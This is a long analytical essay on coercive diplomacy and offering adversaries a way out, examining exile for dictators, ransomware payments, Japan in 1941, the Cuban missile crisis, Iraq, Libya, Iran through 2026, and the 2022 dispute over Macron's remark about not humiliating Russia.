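A way out can do harm even when the threat remains fully believable, if aggressors count on that way out before they act. Exile offers a way to test this, because it has become much less secure for fallen leaders. For most of the twentieth century, a dictator who lost power could often retire to a friendly country. In 1998, governments adopted the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at the request of a Spanish judge. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, and less than three years later Nigeria gave him up for trial.

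In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that international justice has closed off exile for leaders responsible for atrocities, but not for other leaders. He finds that the culpable leaders fight longer civil wars because they have nowhere good to go, but that the prospect of prosecution also deters some leaders from committing atrocities in the first place. His findings give some support both to the argument that trapped leaders hold on and to the argument that offering a soft landing weakens deterrence.

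Which effect matters more depends on their sizes. Suppose, as an invented example, that six rulers in a region commit atrocities when exile is closed, and each fights a civil war for five years, for a total of 30 years of war. If open exile shortened each war to three years, the total would fall unless the number of such rulers rose to ten or more. Years of war are only part of the harm, however, and someone who thinks that mass murderers should stand trial whatever the consequences would reject the trade.

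Closing exile only to guilty rulers has an advantage over closing it to all rulers, because one who has not yet committed atrocities can keep the option of exile by refraining. But once he has committed them, the rule gives him no reason to stop. Criminal law has a similar difficulty. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research finding that even if the death penalty deters a first murder, it does not deter further ones, since the murderer already faces the worst punishment. Making robbery punishable by death could likewise give robbers a reason to kill their victims.

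Rulers also differ in how much they need a foreign refuge. In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that personalist regimes, in which power belongs to one man more than to a party or an army, became less likely to democratise when neighbouring countries had put human rights abusers on trial. They did not find this in other dictatorships. A ruling party or an army can often protect its members after a transition, but a personalist ruler who steps down has little left to protect him. Cebul and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the threat of prosecution might likewise dissuade Venezuela's rulers and their military allies from giving up power.

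Miller found that International Criminal Court indictments reduced attacks on civilians, but only temporarily if the court kept the indictments in place. This bears on whether anyone can restore a way out after the crime. Pauly thinks the attacks fell because armed groups believed that better behaviour would get the charges dropped. Some of the decline might have come anyway, since prosecutors are likely to act after an unusually violent period, though that wouldn't explain why the attacks later returned to their old level. The court may also be more willing to lift an indictment when a group has already begun to change.

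Even if Pauly is right, the finding covers only groups that had already attacked civilians. A court that routinely dropped charges in return for restraint might save lives in the wars it was dealing with, but also lead commanders elsewhere to expect that they could commit crimes now and bargain later. Miller's result can't rule that out, and Krcmaric's evidence on deterrence gives some reason to worry about it.

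An exit of this kind is also hard to guarantee. A host government can promise asylum, but its successor may face pressure to hand the ruler over, and courts elsewhere may never have agreed to the deal. A later legislature can also undo a national amnesty, as Argentina's Congress did in 2003 with laws that had shielded officers of the former military regime. A ruler who knows this history will discount any promise of safety, so the promise will do less to persuade him to end his war and less to tempt the next ruler into starting one.

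## Whether targets with no way out yield or fight

People who recommend leaving an adversary a way out predict that a target without one will refuse and may attack, while those who trust threats predict that it will yield once it is frightened enough. These predictions conflict less than they seem, because a target that doubts a promise to spare it if it complies may still gamble on that promise when the punishment for refusing is terrible.

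A ransomware victim who distrusts the hackers may still do well to pay, although hardly anyone did in the WannaCry attack of 2017. If her files are worth $2,000 to her and the ransom is $300, she should pay if she thinks the chance of getting them back is above 15%. A hospital that would lose $300,000 without its records should pay the same ransom even if it puts the chance at 1%. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that victims are more likely to pay when the ransom is fairly small, when they need their data at once, as hospitals do, or when an insurer covers the cost.

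A month after WannaCry, a similar virus called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to 64 other countries. Analysts concluded that its code contained no key for restoring victims' files, and the two attacks together raised barely $100,000. In 2019 the mayor of Baltimore refused to pay hackers $76,000, partly because he had no guarantee that they would unlock the city's files.

Governments can retaliate more easily than computer owners threatened by an anonymous hacker, and they are more likely to feel that their honour depends on defiance. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang used survey experiments to test whether threats and attacks can make people more determined to resist. They found strong evidence that this happens, and weaker evidence that concern for reputation and honour explains it. If they are right, a threat can make yielding more politically damaging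 even as it makes the consequences of refusing worse. A government that defies a threat may therefore have seen a workable way out but considered it too shameful to take.

### Japan in 1941

In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which had made up about 80 percent of Japan's supply. President Roosevelt had wanted to slip a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then," and his government deliberately left Tokyo unsure how much oil it would allow.

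The embargo led Japan to make offers. On 28 August Kichisaburō Nomura, the Japanese ambassador, proposed significant concessions, including a promise of non-aggression towards Japan's neighbours in language close to what the Americans had asked for in April. On 3 September Roosevelt added two more conditions. Nomura offered further concessions the next day, but the United States rejected those too and broke off the talks.

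On 6 September Japan's leaders met in the emperor's presence. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe said that a permanent embargo would mean "the gradual weakening of our national defense," and the leaders resolved to keep trying diplomacy while preparing for war. Roosevelt reopened negotiations on 17 November. On 26 November, when Nomura was ready to comply, Washington presented ten further demands. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

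*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* follows the political scientist Dale Copeland in concluding that Japan's leaders no longer believed any concession would end the embargo. Copeland calls the two September conditions "deal killers" and thinks Roosevelt knew they were. Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, adds that Japan's leaders compared the attack to a desperate operation on a patient who would otherwise die, rather than seeing it as suicide.

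The September exchange fits this account well, since Japan made an offer and the terms got harder. The November refusal fits less clearly, because the ten demands included withdrawing from China, where Japan had been fighting a full-scale war since 1937. Japanese leaders could have been sure that leaving China would restore their oil supply and still have thought the demand too great. By Pauly's own distinction, they would then have been refusing an excessive demand, and a better assurance would not have changed their answer. The timing also complicates the November case, because the Japanese carriers had already sailed for Hawaii when the demands reached Tokyo, although the government could still have recalled them.

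Historians also disagree about who imposed the embargo. Some, including Jonathan Utley, argue that Roosevelt meant only to restrict the oil, and that officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department made the cutoff total by refusing to release the money Japan needed to pay for it. Others think Roosevelt understood what was happening and allowed it. If Utley is right, Japan had another reason to doubt that a bargain with the president would restore the oil.

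Unlike most punishments, an oil embargo also weakens the target's ability to fight more as time passes. A country under ordinary sanctions can refuse a demand and wait for conditions to improve. Japan was burning through its oil reserves, so every month of waiting left it less able to fight if the talks failed. That helps explain why it attacked when it did, and Japan would have faced this time pressure whatever Washington promised. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by such a militaristic government.

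### The Cuban missile crisis

Khrushchev had a way out in October 1962, and historians disagree about which part of it he needed. The United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba and threatened to invade the island and destroy them. For years American officials described the crisis as a test of nerve. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had blinked.

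Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis left out that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The United States removed them six months later, but members of the administration refused to acknowledge the deal for 25 years. Once it became known, many accounts treated it as the bargain that ended the danger.

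*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* credits mostly a third element, Kennedy's public pledge not to invade Cuba. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask the Soviet leadership to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which offered the pledge but did not mention the Jupiters. Robert Jervis also concluded that Khrushchev would have settled for the pledge alone. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view.

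Khrushchev's letters give some support to each side. On 26 October he asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he broadcast a second letter also demanding the removal of American missiles from Turkey. He was evidently willing to consider settling for the pledge, but he hoped to get more. Nobody can know how long he would have held out for more if American preparations had looked less alarming.

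The pledge is also hard to classify. Kennedy offered to leave Cuba alone generally, whereas a bare assurance would have promised only not to attack it over the missiles once they were gone. The United States had sponsored the Bay of Pigs invasion eighteen months earlier, and Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to prevent another invasion. The pledge was therefore partly a concession, since it gave him part of what he claimed to have wanted from the start. It also helped him save face, because he could tell the world that he had saved Cuba. The case is therefore better evidence that exits work in general than that assurances work better than concessions. It is poor evidence that an exit would have worked without the threat, since Khrushchev had been free not to send the missiles in the first place.

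Keeping the trade secret protected Kennedy from the reaction of voters and allies, but Khrushchev knew exactly what Kennedy was offering. If the offer made Kennedy look weak to Khrushchev, it didn't do so enough to stop Khrushchev from withdrawing the missiles.

### Iraq from the Gulf War to the invasion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept sanctions on Iraq and required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had destroyed its stocks of these weapons by 1992 but hid much of what it had done. American forces later captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, so scholars know unusually well what he thought compliance would bring.

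In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, after objecting for two years that it violated Iraqi sovereignty. The CIA later judged that Saddam had hoped this would get the sanctions lifted immediately. When they stayed in place, he tried coercion himself, moving troops towards Kuwait in October 1994 and planning to withdraw them in exchange for an end to the sanctions. The United States held the coalition together, and he backed down.

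In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run many of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors. Iraq then handed over many documents that it said Kamil had hidden on his chicken farm. Pauly takes this as evidence that Saddam admitted things once he assumed his enemies already knew them. The CIA concluded in 2004 that the handover had been a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. But in 1995 the documents revealed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, and the inspectors became more distrustful.

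American officials meanwhile made relief look less likely. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, briefly resumed under threat of attack, and then let the United States and Britain bomb it for four days in December. It still refused to readmit the inspectors afterwards.

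In that remark, Saddam came close to saying that p equals q. But he may also have had other reasons to resist. The CIA thought international support for the sanctions was fading by the summer of 1995. That April, the Security Council had approved a program to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, though Iraq at first turned it down. A ruler who expects the pressure to weaken has good reason to stop making concessions, whether or not he trusts his enemies. After his capture, Saddam also told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was. These explanations are compatible with Pauly's, though they leave less for it to explain.

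In 2002, by contrast, Saddam let inspectors back in as an American invasion loomed, although he had less reason than ever to think cooperating would save him. Pauly says his theory fails this test. The original inequality is consistent with Saddam's decision, because an invasion that would end his rule was a far larger punishment than sanctions, so cooperation was worth trying even if it improved his chances only slightly.

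Historians dispute whether President George W. Bush was still trying to coerce Saddam Hussein as the 2003 invasion of Iraq approached. Melvyn Leffler argues that the administration adopted coercive diplomacy without deciding whether it wanted disarmament or a new government. Steve Coll thinks its policy was closer to a test designed for Saddam to fail. In March 2003 Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. He had already said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left. Saddam stayed, but because he had no banned arsenal left to surrender and the invasion was coming anyway, his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done with a real way out.

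### Libya's bargain and its aftermath

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein five days earlier, and Vice President Dick Cheney often mentioned the timing in his 2004 campaign speeches. On this account, Saddam's capture frightened Muammar Qaddafi into giving up the programs.

The record of the negotiations fits that account less well. Fear of the United States rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Qaddafi responded by expanding his nuclear program. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid A. Q. Khan, who ran a Pakistani black-market network, $100 million to $200 million for a complete centrifuge plant. Secret talks with American and British officials began in March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap and told his foreign minister, "They will laugh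 at us and document that we have WMD."

Qaddafi had agreed to almost everything before Saddam was captured, but the capture frightened him and he hesitated. Pauly reports that Libya suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that the United States wouldn't try to overthrow him. In a half-hour telephone call, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, promised a positive response if Qaddafi was open about his weapons. That promise ended the delay, and the announcement followed within days.

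That sequence is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that assurance matters, because so little else changed in those few days. Fear may still have mattered over the whole year. Sanctions had left Libya producing half as much oil as in the 1970s, and Pauly accepts that the war in Iraq made Qaddafi more willing to take a chance. The Americans had also stopped seeking his removal, which made their demand much smaller and their assurance better. And they had kept known hard-liners such as John Bolton, a senior State Department official, out of the talks. When agents seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October, Bolton wanted to announce it at a press conference, but the CIA showed the Libyans the evidence in private.

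In March 2011 the United States, Britain and their allies began air strikes against Qaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him in October. Britain had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya. Officials in Washington hardly discussed the 2003 nuclear bargain with Qaddafi. President Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried about the message to countries such as Iran, and that the conversation then moved on. Supporters of the intervention could say that the bargain concerned weapons and gave Qaddafi no licence to massacre civilians. A government considering disarmament may not find that distinction reassuring, because it too might face an uprising.

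Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said publicly that Libya's disarmament had been a way to make the country defenceless before an invasion. In 2018, when Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea, a senior North Korean official angrily rejected the comparison.

Qaddafi's fall probably didn't change North Korea's policy much. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, while Qaddafi was still in power and on good terms with the West. The quarrel over Bolton's remark also didn't stop Kim Jong Un from meeting Trump in Singapore a few weeks later. Qaddafi's fall gave North Korea a better argument for keeping its bombs, and it may have strengthened a decision that Kim's father had already made.

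### Iran's retreat in 2003 and the deal of 2015

Iran in 2003 is the best example for people who put threats first. Its leaders had approved a secret plan to build five ten-kiloton nuclear warheads. That autumn, with American armies in Iraq and Afghanistan, they stopped the plan, suspended uranium enrichment and accepted stricter inspections. Washington had promised them nothing. Iran reportedly sent a letter offering to discuss its nuclear program and regional security, and asking first that the United States stop interfering in its political system. The Bush administration didn't reply.

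Pauly concedes that this is largely inconsistent with his theory, but he points out that Iran gave up only part of its program. Documents that Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018 show that some weapons research continued in forms that were easier to deny. In 2005 and 2006, as the danger of invasion receded, Iran resumed the work it had suspended. So a frightened target with no assurance may well yield but keep the means to reverse course when the fear passes.

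The table gives Pauly's ratings of the pressure on Iran in each later period, together with what Iran did about its nuclear program.

| Period | Threat | Assurance | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | High | Low | Partial concessions |
| 2006 | Medium | Low | No concessions |
| 2009–11 | Medium | Low | No concessions |
| 2012–15 | High | High | Accepted the nuclear deal |
| 2017–18 | High | Low | No concessions |
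| From 2018 | High | Lower | No concessions |

Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in return for relief from the nuclear sanctions. Pauly attributes the deal to three changes in the coercers' behavior. They separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and terrorism, so Iran could get relief without settling those other disputes. They did not force Iran to confess to its past weapons work, which their intelligence agencies already knew about. And the United States restrained Israel from attacking on its own, partly by sending so many senior officials there that an air strike would have endangered or embarrassed one of them. Gary Samore, a White House adviser at the time, said the visits were a deliberate strategy.

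Other explanations remain. Iran's economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to seek sanctions relief, and that August the United States offered to consider letting Iran enrich a little uranium. Pauly replies that the secret talks had begun the year before Rouhani's election, and that everyone could see by 2006 that a deal would leave Iran with some enrichment. But that expectation was still weaker than an offer, so the smaller U.S. demand probably explains a good part of Iran's agreement.

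His best evidence is that Iran made no concessions after President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions about as painful as the earlier ones. If pain alone had produced the 2015 deal, it should have worked again. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Iran now faced larger demands as well as a coercer that had just broken its word. Trump's government wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether and to end its support for armed groups abroad.

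### Iran since June 2025

American and Iranian officials were negotiating again in the spring of 2025. On 13 June, two days before they were due to meet in Oman, Israel attacked Iran, and nine days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The two governments held more talks in February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February and killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader.

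Iran had not accepted the American terms either time it was attacked during negotiations. Trump said in June 2025 that he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that the attack came on day 61. On that view, the strikes punished a refusal and made the next threat more believable. Iranians could also reasonably take the attacks as proof that talking to Washington was useless. The strikes could have raised Iran's estimate of the chance of being punished both if it refused and if it complied, and whether it then had more or less reason to comply depended on which estimate had risen further.

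Iran fought back in 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Persian Gulf's oil. The United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two sides announced a preliminary agreement to end the war and reopen the strait. The agreement left the nuclear program to later talks, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026). This was close to what Pauly recommends, since Iran could get relief from the war without first settling the hardest question. Trump had announced the blockade on 13 April; he suspended it on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July after the agreement collapsed, according to the Russian magazine *Эксперт* (*Expert*). Separating demands evidently isn't enough when neither side trusts the other to carry out the first step.

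On 21 August Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, admitted that the economic damage from the blockade was "severe" and rebuked colleagues who opposed a peace deal (Hallas, 2026, *Iran's president calls for immediate end to war with US*). His remarks suggest that Iran's leaders disagreed about whether to settle, so it may be misleading to ask what "Iran" thought its choices were.

In September Iran proposed a seven-step plan. The United States would end the blockade, Iran would open the strait, and the United States would then permit Iranian oil sales and cancel its new sanctions. Iran would return to nuclear talks only after checking that the United States had met all its conditions. Trump rejected the plan. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that by early November Iran had condensed the plan so that both sides could carry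 it out in two days, but that Iranian sources still thought a new American attack was more likely than a deal.

Iran's order of steps fits a government that wants proof of relief before it gives up anything important. It also fits one that wants the blockade lifted and has no intention of giving up its nuclear program. Hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium remain hidden in Iran. Salem, in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, describes the stockpile as leverage in the talks. If Iran hands it over first, it loses its best protection against a broken promise. The United States, however, would lose much of its power to get the uranium by lifting the blockade first.

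After his party lost the midterm elections in November, Trump said that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress towards an agreement, which is a nearly textbook coercive assurance. But on 1 December he said that the United States no longer wanted any deal and would continue the blockade for as long as necessary. Three days later he said that it "would make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, as CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported. If he meant what he said about a deal, the blockade was no longer coercion, because Iran could do nothing to end it. Pauly makes the same point about the last years of sanctions on Iraq, which may have been meant only to keep Saddam weak.

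Iran is also a coercer. It keeps the strait closed to force an end to the blockade, and it has done little to help Trump retreat. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's security council, said there would be no exceptions to the seven conditions and accused Trump of lacking "the courage to admit defeat." If Trump reopened the strait on those terms, he would have to accept that description. Oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war, and 17 ships had reported attacks in November, yet neither government had yielded or gone back to full-scale war. Each seemed to think it could hold out longer than the other.

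### How much the cases can prove

Iran in late 2026 and Iraq in 1998 show that a target can endure the punishment instead of yielding or fighting. Of the targets that saw little hope in complying, only Japan started a war, and its oil was running out. The argument for leaving an exit because cornered enemies attack therefore relies on an outcome that was rare in these cases, although one such war can matter more than many refusals to comply.

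Pauly also rates the pressure on Libya at several points between 1980 and 2003. Together with his ratings for Iran, these give twelve episodes in which he considers the threats at least moderately believable. The target made the nuclear concessions in both episodes where assurance was high, but made partial concessions in only one of the ten where it was low. The difference is large, but the episodes come from two countries facing mostly the same coercer, and Pauly blames two of the Libyan refusals on excessive demands.

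Pauly also assigned the ratings knowing how each episode ended. Blair's telephone call looks like a credible assurance partly because Qaddafi went through with the deal. If Qaddafi had backed out, a historian might have described the same call as too little, too late. Pauly guards against this by looking for moments when one thing changed suddenly, such as Kamil's defection, and by naming the episodes his theory can't explain. These precautions make individual judgments more believable, but a few well-documented disputes still aren't a representative sample of all threats. He chose nuclear disputes where the coercer and the target were not allies and the target often had something to hide. A target has the most reason to fear what a concession will reveal under those conditions.

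A target's own testimony has a different weakness, because a government has much to gain from saying "we had no choice." The claim shifts blame for a war or a nuclear bomb onto the enemy, as it did for the South African officials who said they would have faced punishment anyway. Iranian diplomats told the UN's nuclear agency for years that concessions had only brought harsher treatment, and they had reason to say so even if they didn't believe it. Governments that claim they can't retreat sometimes do, as Russia did more than once in 2022.

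Private records are better evidence than public statements. Saddam had no foreign audience to impress when he complained to his advisers about the sanctions, although the advisers had good reason to agree with him. Similar records for Japan include those of the conference of 6 September 1941, where Konoe was arguing for a policy as well as describing a predicament. Historians don't yet have records of Iran's leaders' private discussions in 2026, so they can't tell how far Iran's demand for relief before nuclear talks reflects fear of another broken promise and how far it reflects a decision to keep the uranium.

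## The 2022 dispute over humiliating Russia

People arguing about off-ramps now usually have in mind Russia's war in Ukraine, and often a remark French President Emmanuel Macron made about it in June 2022. By then the Russian army had failed to take Kyiv but still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. Ukraine's supporters had imposed sanctions and were sending weapons, but they hadn't agreed on how the war should end, or on how much they should care how the ending looked to Vladimir Putin.

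### Macron's remark and the replies

Macron had raised the idea a month earlier. In Strasbourg on 9 May, he said that Ukraine and Russia would eventually have to make peace around one table and couldn't do so by excluding or humiliating each other. He also recalled the "diktat" of 1919, when the victors of the First World War imposed reparations and territorial losses on Germany (Sandford, 2022, *What has Macron said about the need not to 'humiliate Russia'?*). Four days later, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said it was inappropriate for world leaders to suggest that he give up some of Ukraine's sovereignty so that Putin could save face (Bugriy, 2022, *Macron’s France Struggles to Chart Course in Russia’s War on Ukraine*).

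The long phone calls that Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, were making to Putin already annoyed people in the Baltic states. Kristi Raik, director of the Estonian Foreign Policy Institute, said she wasn't against all contact between Western leaders and Putin, but she found the way Macron and Scholz went about it "deeply counterproductive," according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Eesti.ca.

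On 3 June, French regional newspapers interviewed Macron, mostly about domestic politics. A journalist asked whether arms deliveries and the wish of some of Russia's neighbours to join NATO risked escalation. Macron said the situation was worrying and that he had spent about a hundred hours talking to Putin since December. He added that "we must not humiliate Russia so that the day the fighting stops" there could be a diplomatic way out, and that France's role was to mediate.

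Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, replied the next day that such calls "can only humiliate France and every other country that would call for it." He wrote that Russia was humiliating itself and that everyone would do better to put it in its place (Ukrinform, *FM Kuleba*). Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, agreed that Russia had humiliated itself, and Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, saw little need to worry about Putin's feelings (BOL News, *Estonia and Lithuania slam French president’s demand*). Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, asked a German newspaper, "Did anyone say that Adolf Hitler must save face?" (DW, *Polish president*, 2022). According to the same report, Macron said Zelensky had asked him to keep calling Putin.

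Macron explained his position on 15 June at a military base in Romania, the day before he went to Kyiv. According to the transcript, *Prises de parole du Président de la République lors du point presse* (Macron, 2022), he said that Russia would still be Europe's neighbour tomorrow and would still have nuclear weapons. He hoped that Ukraine would win. Once it had, and above all once the firing could stop, Ukraine's leaders would have to negotiate with Russia, and Europeans would be at the table with security guarantees. He objected to talk of making war on the Russian people and destroying them.

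### How far the critics answered him

Macron proposed giving Russia a way out after the fighting ended. In the same interview he pointed to a new embargo on 90 percent of Russia's oil and to continuing deliveries of weapons, without proposing to cut back on either. Mujtaba Rahman of Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, complained that critics thought Macron wanted "some kind of going-home present" for Putin, when Macron had never said anything like it. Michel Duclos of the Institut Montaigne, quoted by longonenews, noted that Macron's wording presupposes that Russia will lose. Macron was recommending a way for Russia to save face, and perhaps an assurance that the winners would not try to ruin it, rather than a concession.

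Many of the replies therefore addressed a proposal other than Macron's. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, hoped that Macron wouldn't accept the annexation of conquered land in order to spare Putin. Ian Bremmer, the founder of Rahman's firm, went further in *Macron's speech weakens the West's unity against Putin*, saying that Macron expected Russia to end up with more territory than it had held before February and saw no reason to delay accepting that outcome. Bremmer may have been right about Macron's private opinion, but Macron didn't say this in the interview. Others feared that France and Germany wanted Ukraine to give up land, but *Macron draws new wave of criticism over Russia comments* notes that no public statement from Paris or Berlin supported the fear.

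Macron's wording did leave room for that reading, though. He wanted the way out to open on "the day the fighting stops," but he didn't say when the duty not to humiliate Russia applied. If Russia had to reach that day unhumiliated, others had to avoid humiliating it before then, and the obvious way to humiliate an army is to beat it. He was also answering a question about escalation during the war. B2's *Ne pas humilier la Russie* (2022) argues that Macron had been talking about the war itself and applied the phrase to the post-war period only when he explained it in Romania. That is a bit unfair, given what he had said in Strasbourg. But B2 also reports that requests for an explanation, from its own and other journalists, went unanswered for ten days, which gave the least charitable reading plenty of time to become established.

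The critics were also judging Macron himself, who had not yet visited Kyiv during the war, although many other leaders had. France had publicly pledged $0.19 billion in military aid up to 10 May, less than Latvia or Estonia by the count that Bugriy cites, although French howitzers were by then performing well at the front. Listeners are more likely to see an offer of a way out as weakness when they already doubt the speaker's resolve. The same remark from the Polish president would probably have caused much less trouble.

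### Why keep an exit in view

The political scientist Frédéric Charillon defends Macron in *‘But at the Same Time…’* (2022), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think-tank. The French government thought that talking to an adversary helps both sides avoid misunderstandings that lead to escalation, and that a settlement is easier to reach if everyone has a way out. French officials cited the Cuban missile crisis, in which the two sides kept talking while standing firm. Charillon also thinks Macron's position resembled President Biden's, since Biden was arming Ukraine while insisting he didn't want a war with Russia.

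Even the Ukrainians who were angriest with Macron expected to negotiate at some point. David Arakhamia, a member of Ukraine's negotiating team, said on the day of Macron's interview that Ukraine could start a new round of talks once new Western weapons had strengthened its position. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, saw no point in talking until Ukraine had pushed the Russians back as far as possible towards the border. The Cyprus Mail reported both remarks below Kuleba's rebuke. Macron, at least in his Romanian version, also wanted talks to follow Ukrainian success. They disagreed mostly about whether anyone should discuss sparing Russia humiliation before then.

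The day after the Romanian press conference, Olivier Schmitt, a French scholar of war, criticized Macron for predicting that sparing Russia humiliation would help without explaining why. Schmitt argues in *Il ne faut pas humilier la Russie* (2022) that this omission made Macron's policy closer to an act of faith.

At least two arguments could fill the gap, and they call for different exits. The first is that Putin would be less likely to do something desperate during the war if losing it didn't mean losing everything. That exit has to be open, and visible to Putin personally, during the fighting. The second is that a peace Russians can live with is less likely to produce another war in twenty years. That exit can wait for the peace conference, and its main beneficiaries may be Putin's successors. Macron's reference to 1919 fits the second argument. Barnhart's finding that humiliated states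 are more likely to use force later also fits it loosely, although Schmitt remarks, somewhat mischievously, that by this reasoning everyone should take great care not to humiliate Ukraine.

Biden was thinking about the war itself. At a fundraiser in New York on 6 October 2022, he told donors that his government was trying to work out what Putin's off-ramp was. He said Putin stood to lose significant power inside Russia as well as face (Biden 2022, *Remarks at a Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee Reception in New York*). Biden's worry was closer than Macron's to the problem of the losing leader who gambles because defeat would ruin him. His remarks also caused less of a quarrel among the allies than Macron's did, perhaps because his government was sending so many more weapons.

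### Why talking about one might do harm

Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare, makes the best case against Macron in RUSI's *Macron Must Avoid the Immolation of French Influence*. He accepts that the war might end in negotiation, and argues that working out in private which compromises Moscow might accept is sensible preparation. He objected to doing it in public and before the talks, because Macron had made a concession and got nothing for it. A promise not to humiliate Putin also gives him a veto, since only he can say what humiliates him. He can call any proposal humiliating and wait for a better one.

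This is a strong point, and it applies to face-saving covers generally. A government can't check whether its target feels dishonoured the way it can check whether it has lifted a sanction. Schmitt asks whether Russia would be humiliated by a return to the lines of 23 February 2022, by the loss of the Donbas, or only by the loss of Crimea. Macron could have avoided this problem by naming particular things that the winners wouldn't do, such as march on Moscow or put reparations on the scale of 1919 into the treaty. He could have defined the terms of that offer himself, whereas "We must not humiliate Russia" left the Kremlin to decide what counted as humiliation.

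Watling also thought it was too early. Neither side was yet stuck in the mutually painful stalemate that Zartman considers necessary, and Russia hadn't given up its largest aims. A negotiator who suggests concessions just to start talks encourages an unyielding opponent to threaten to walk out. Schmitt makes a related argument from Dan Reiter's book *How Wars End*. Reiter thinks wars end when each side learns how strong and determined the other is and believes the other will keep an agreement. If so, Ukraine's friends should have armed it and thought about how to enforce a settlement before they worried about Russian emotions.

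Bremmer objected to Macron's remark because he thought it signalled to Putin that the Western coalition was splitting and that Russia only had to hold on. It's hard to know how much the remark itself influenced Putin. Bremmer lists several other reasons for Putin to think time was on his side, including Hungary's reluctance over sanctions, Henry Kissinger's call for negotiations and American complaints about a $40 billion aid bill. Bugriy notes that on 7 June the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti seized on Macron's words, concluding that the West recognised Russia's superiority and knew that Russia would win. But Russian state media would have drawn that conclusion from nearly anything, and it doesn't show what Putin believed.

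The remark also didn't earn France any goodwill in Moscow. Days earlier, Russia's foreign minister had accused Paris of stirring up Ukrainian Nazism. The damage is easier to see among France's allies. Diplomats asked B2's correspondent why Macron had said it, and why then. If governments trying to coerce an adversary together don't trust one another, they will find it hard to agree later on what they can promise it.

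Some critics added that giving Russia an easy way out would reward its aggression and encourage future aggressors. That objection applies to letting Russia keep the territory it had seized, which McFaul and Zelensky feared, but hardly at all to promising not to gloat.

### Whether Putin could build his own exit

The historian Timothy Snyder thought the discussion rested on a misunderstanding of Russia. His essay, IWM's *The Folly of "Off-Ramps"* (2022), came out on 1 June, two days before Macron's interview, so he was responding to the general idea and not to Macron's remark. Snyder argues that Putin's power depends on his control of Russian television, not on what happens in Ukraine. If Putin decides he is losing, he can declare victory and change the subject. In his view, Western leaders who ask Ukrainians to give up land so that Putin can claim victory are asking real people to suffer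 for a story that Russian propagandists could make up on their own.

Snyder gives two examples of how quickly Russian media can change the subject. Until late February 2022 they treated the idea of an invasion as an American invention, and a few days later they treated the invasion as inevitable and righteous. In 2015, after the earlier intervention in Ukraine fell short of its aims, they switched overnight from Ukraine to Syria. In another example, from a June 2022 PRIO blog post, Putin played down the growth of NATO once Finland and Sweden decided to join, even though stopping that growth had been a leading Russian war aim.

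Snyder's argument is strong, because a target that can lower its own cost of yielding doesn't need the threatener to do it. On his account, Putin's political cost of yielding (H) was already close to zero. He adds that the Russian army wasn't cornered either, since a defeated unit could cross back into Russia. Kallas made the same point that month when she said that Putin could go home.

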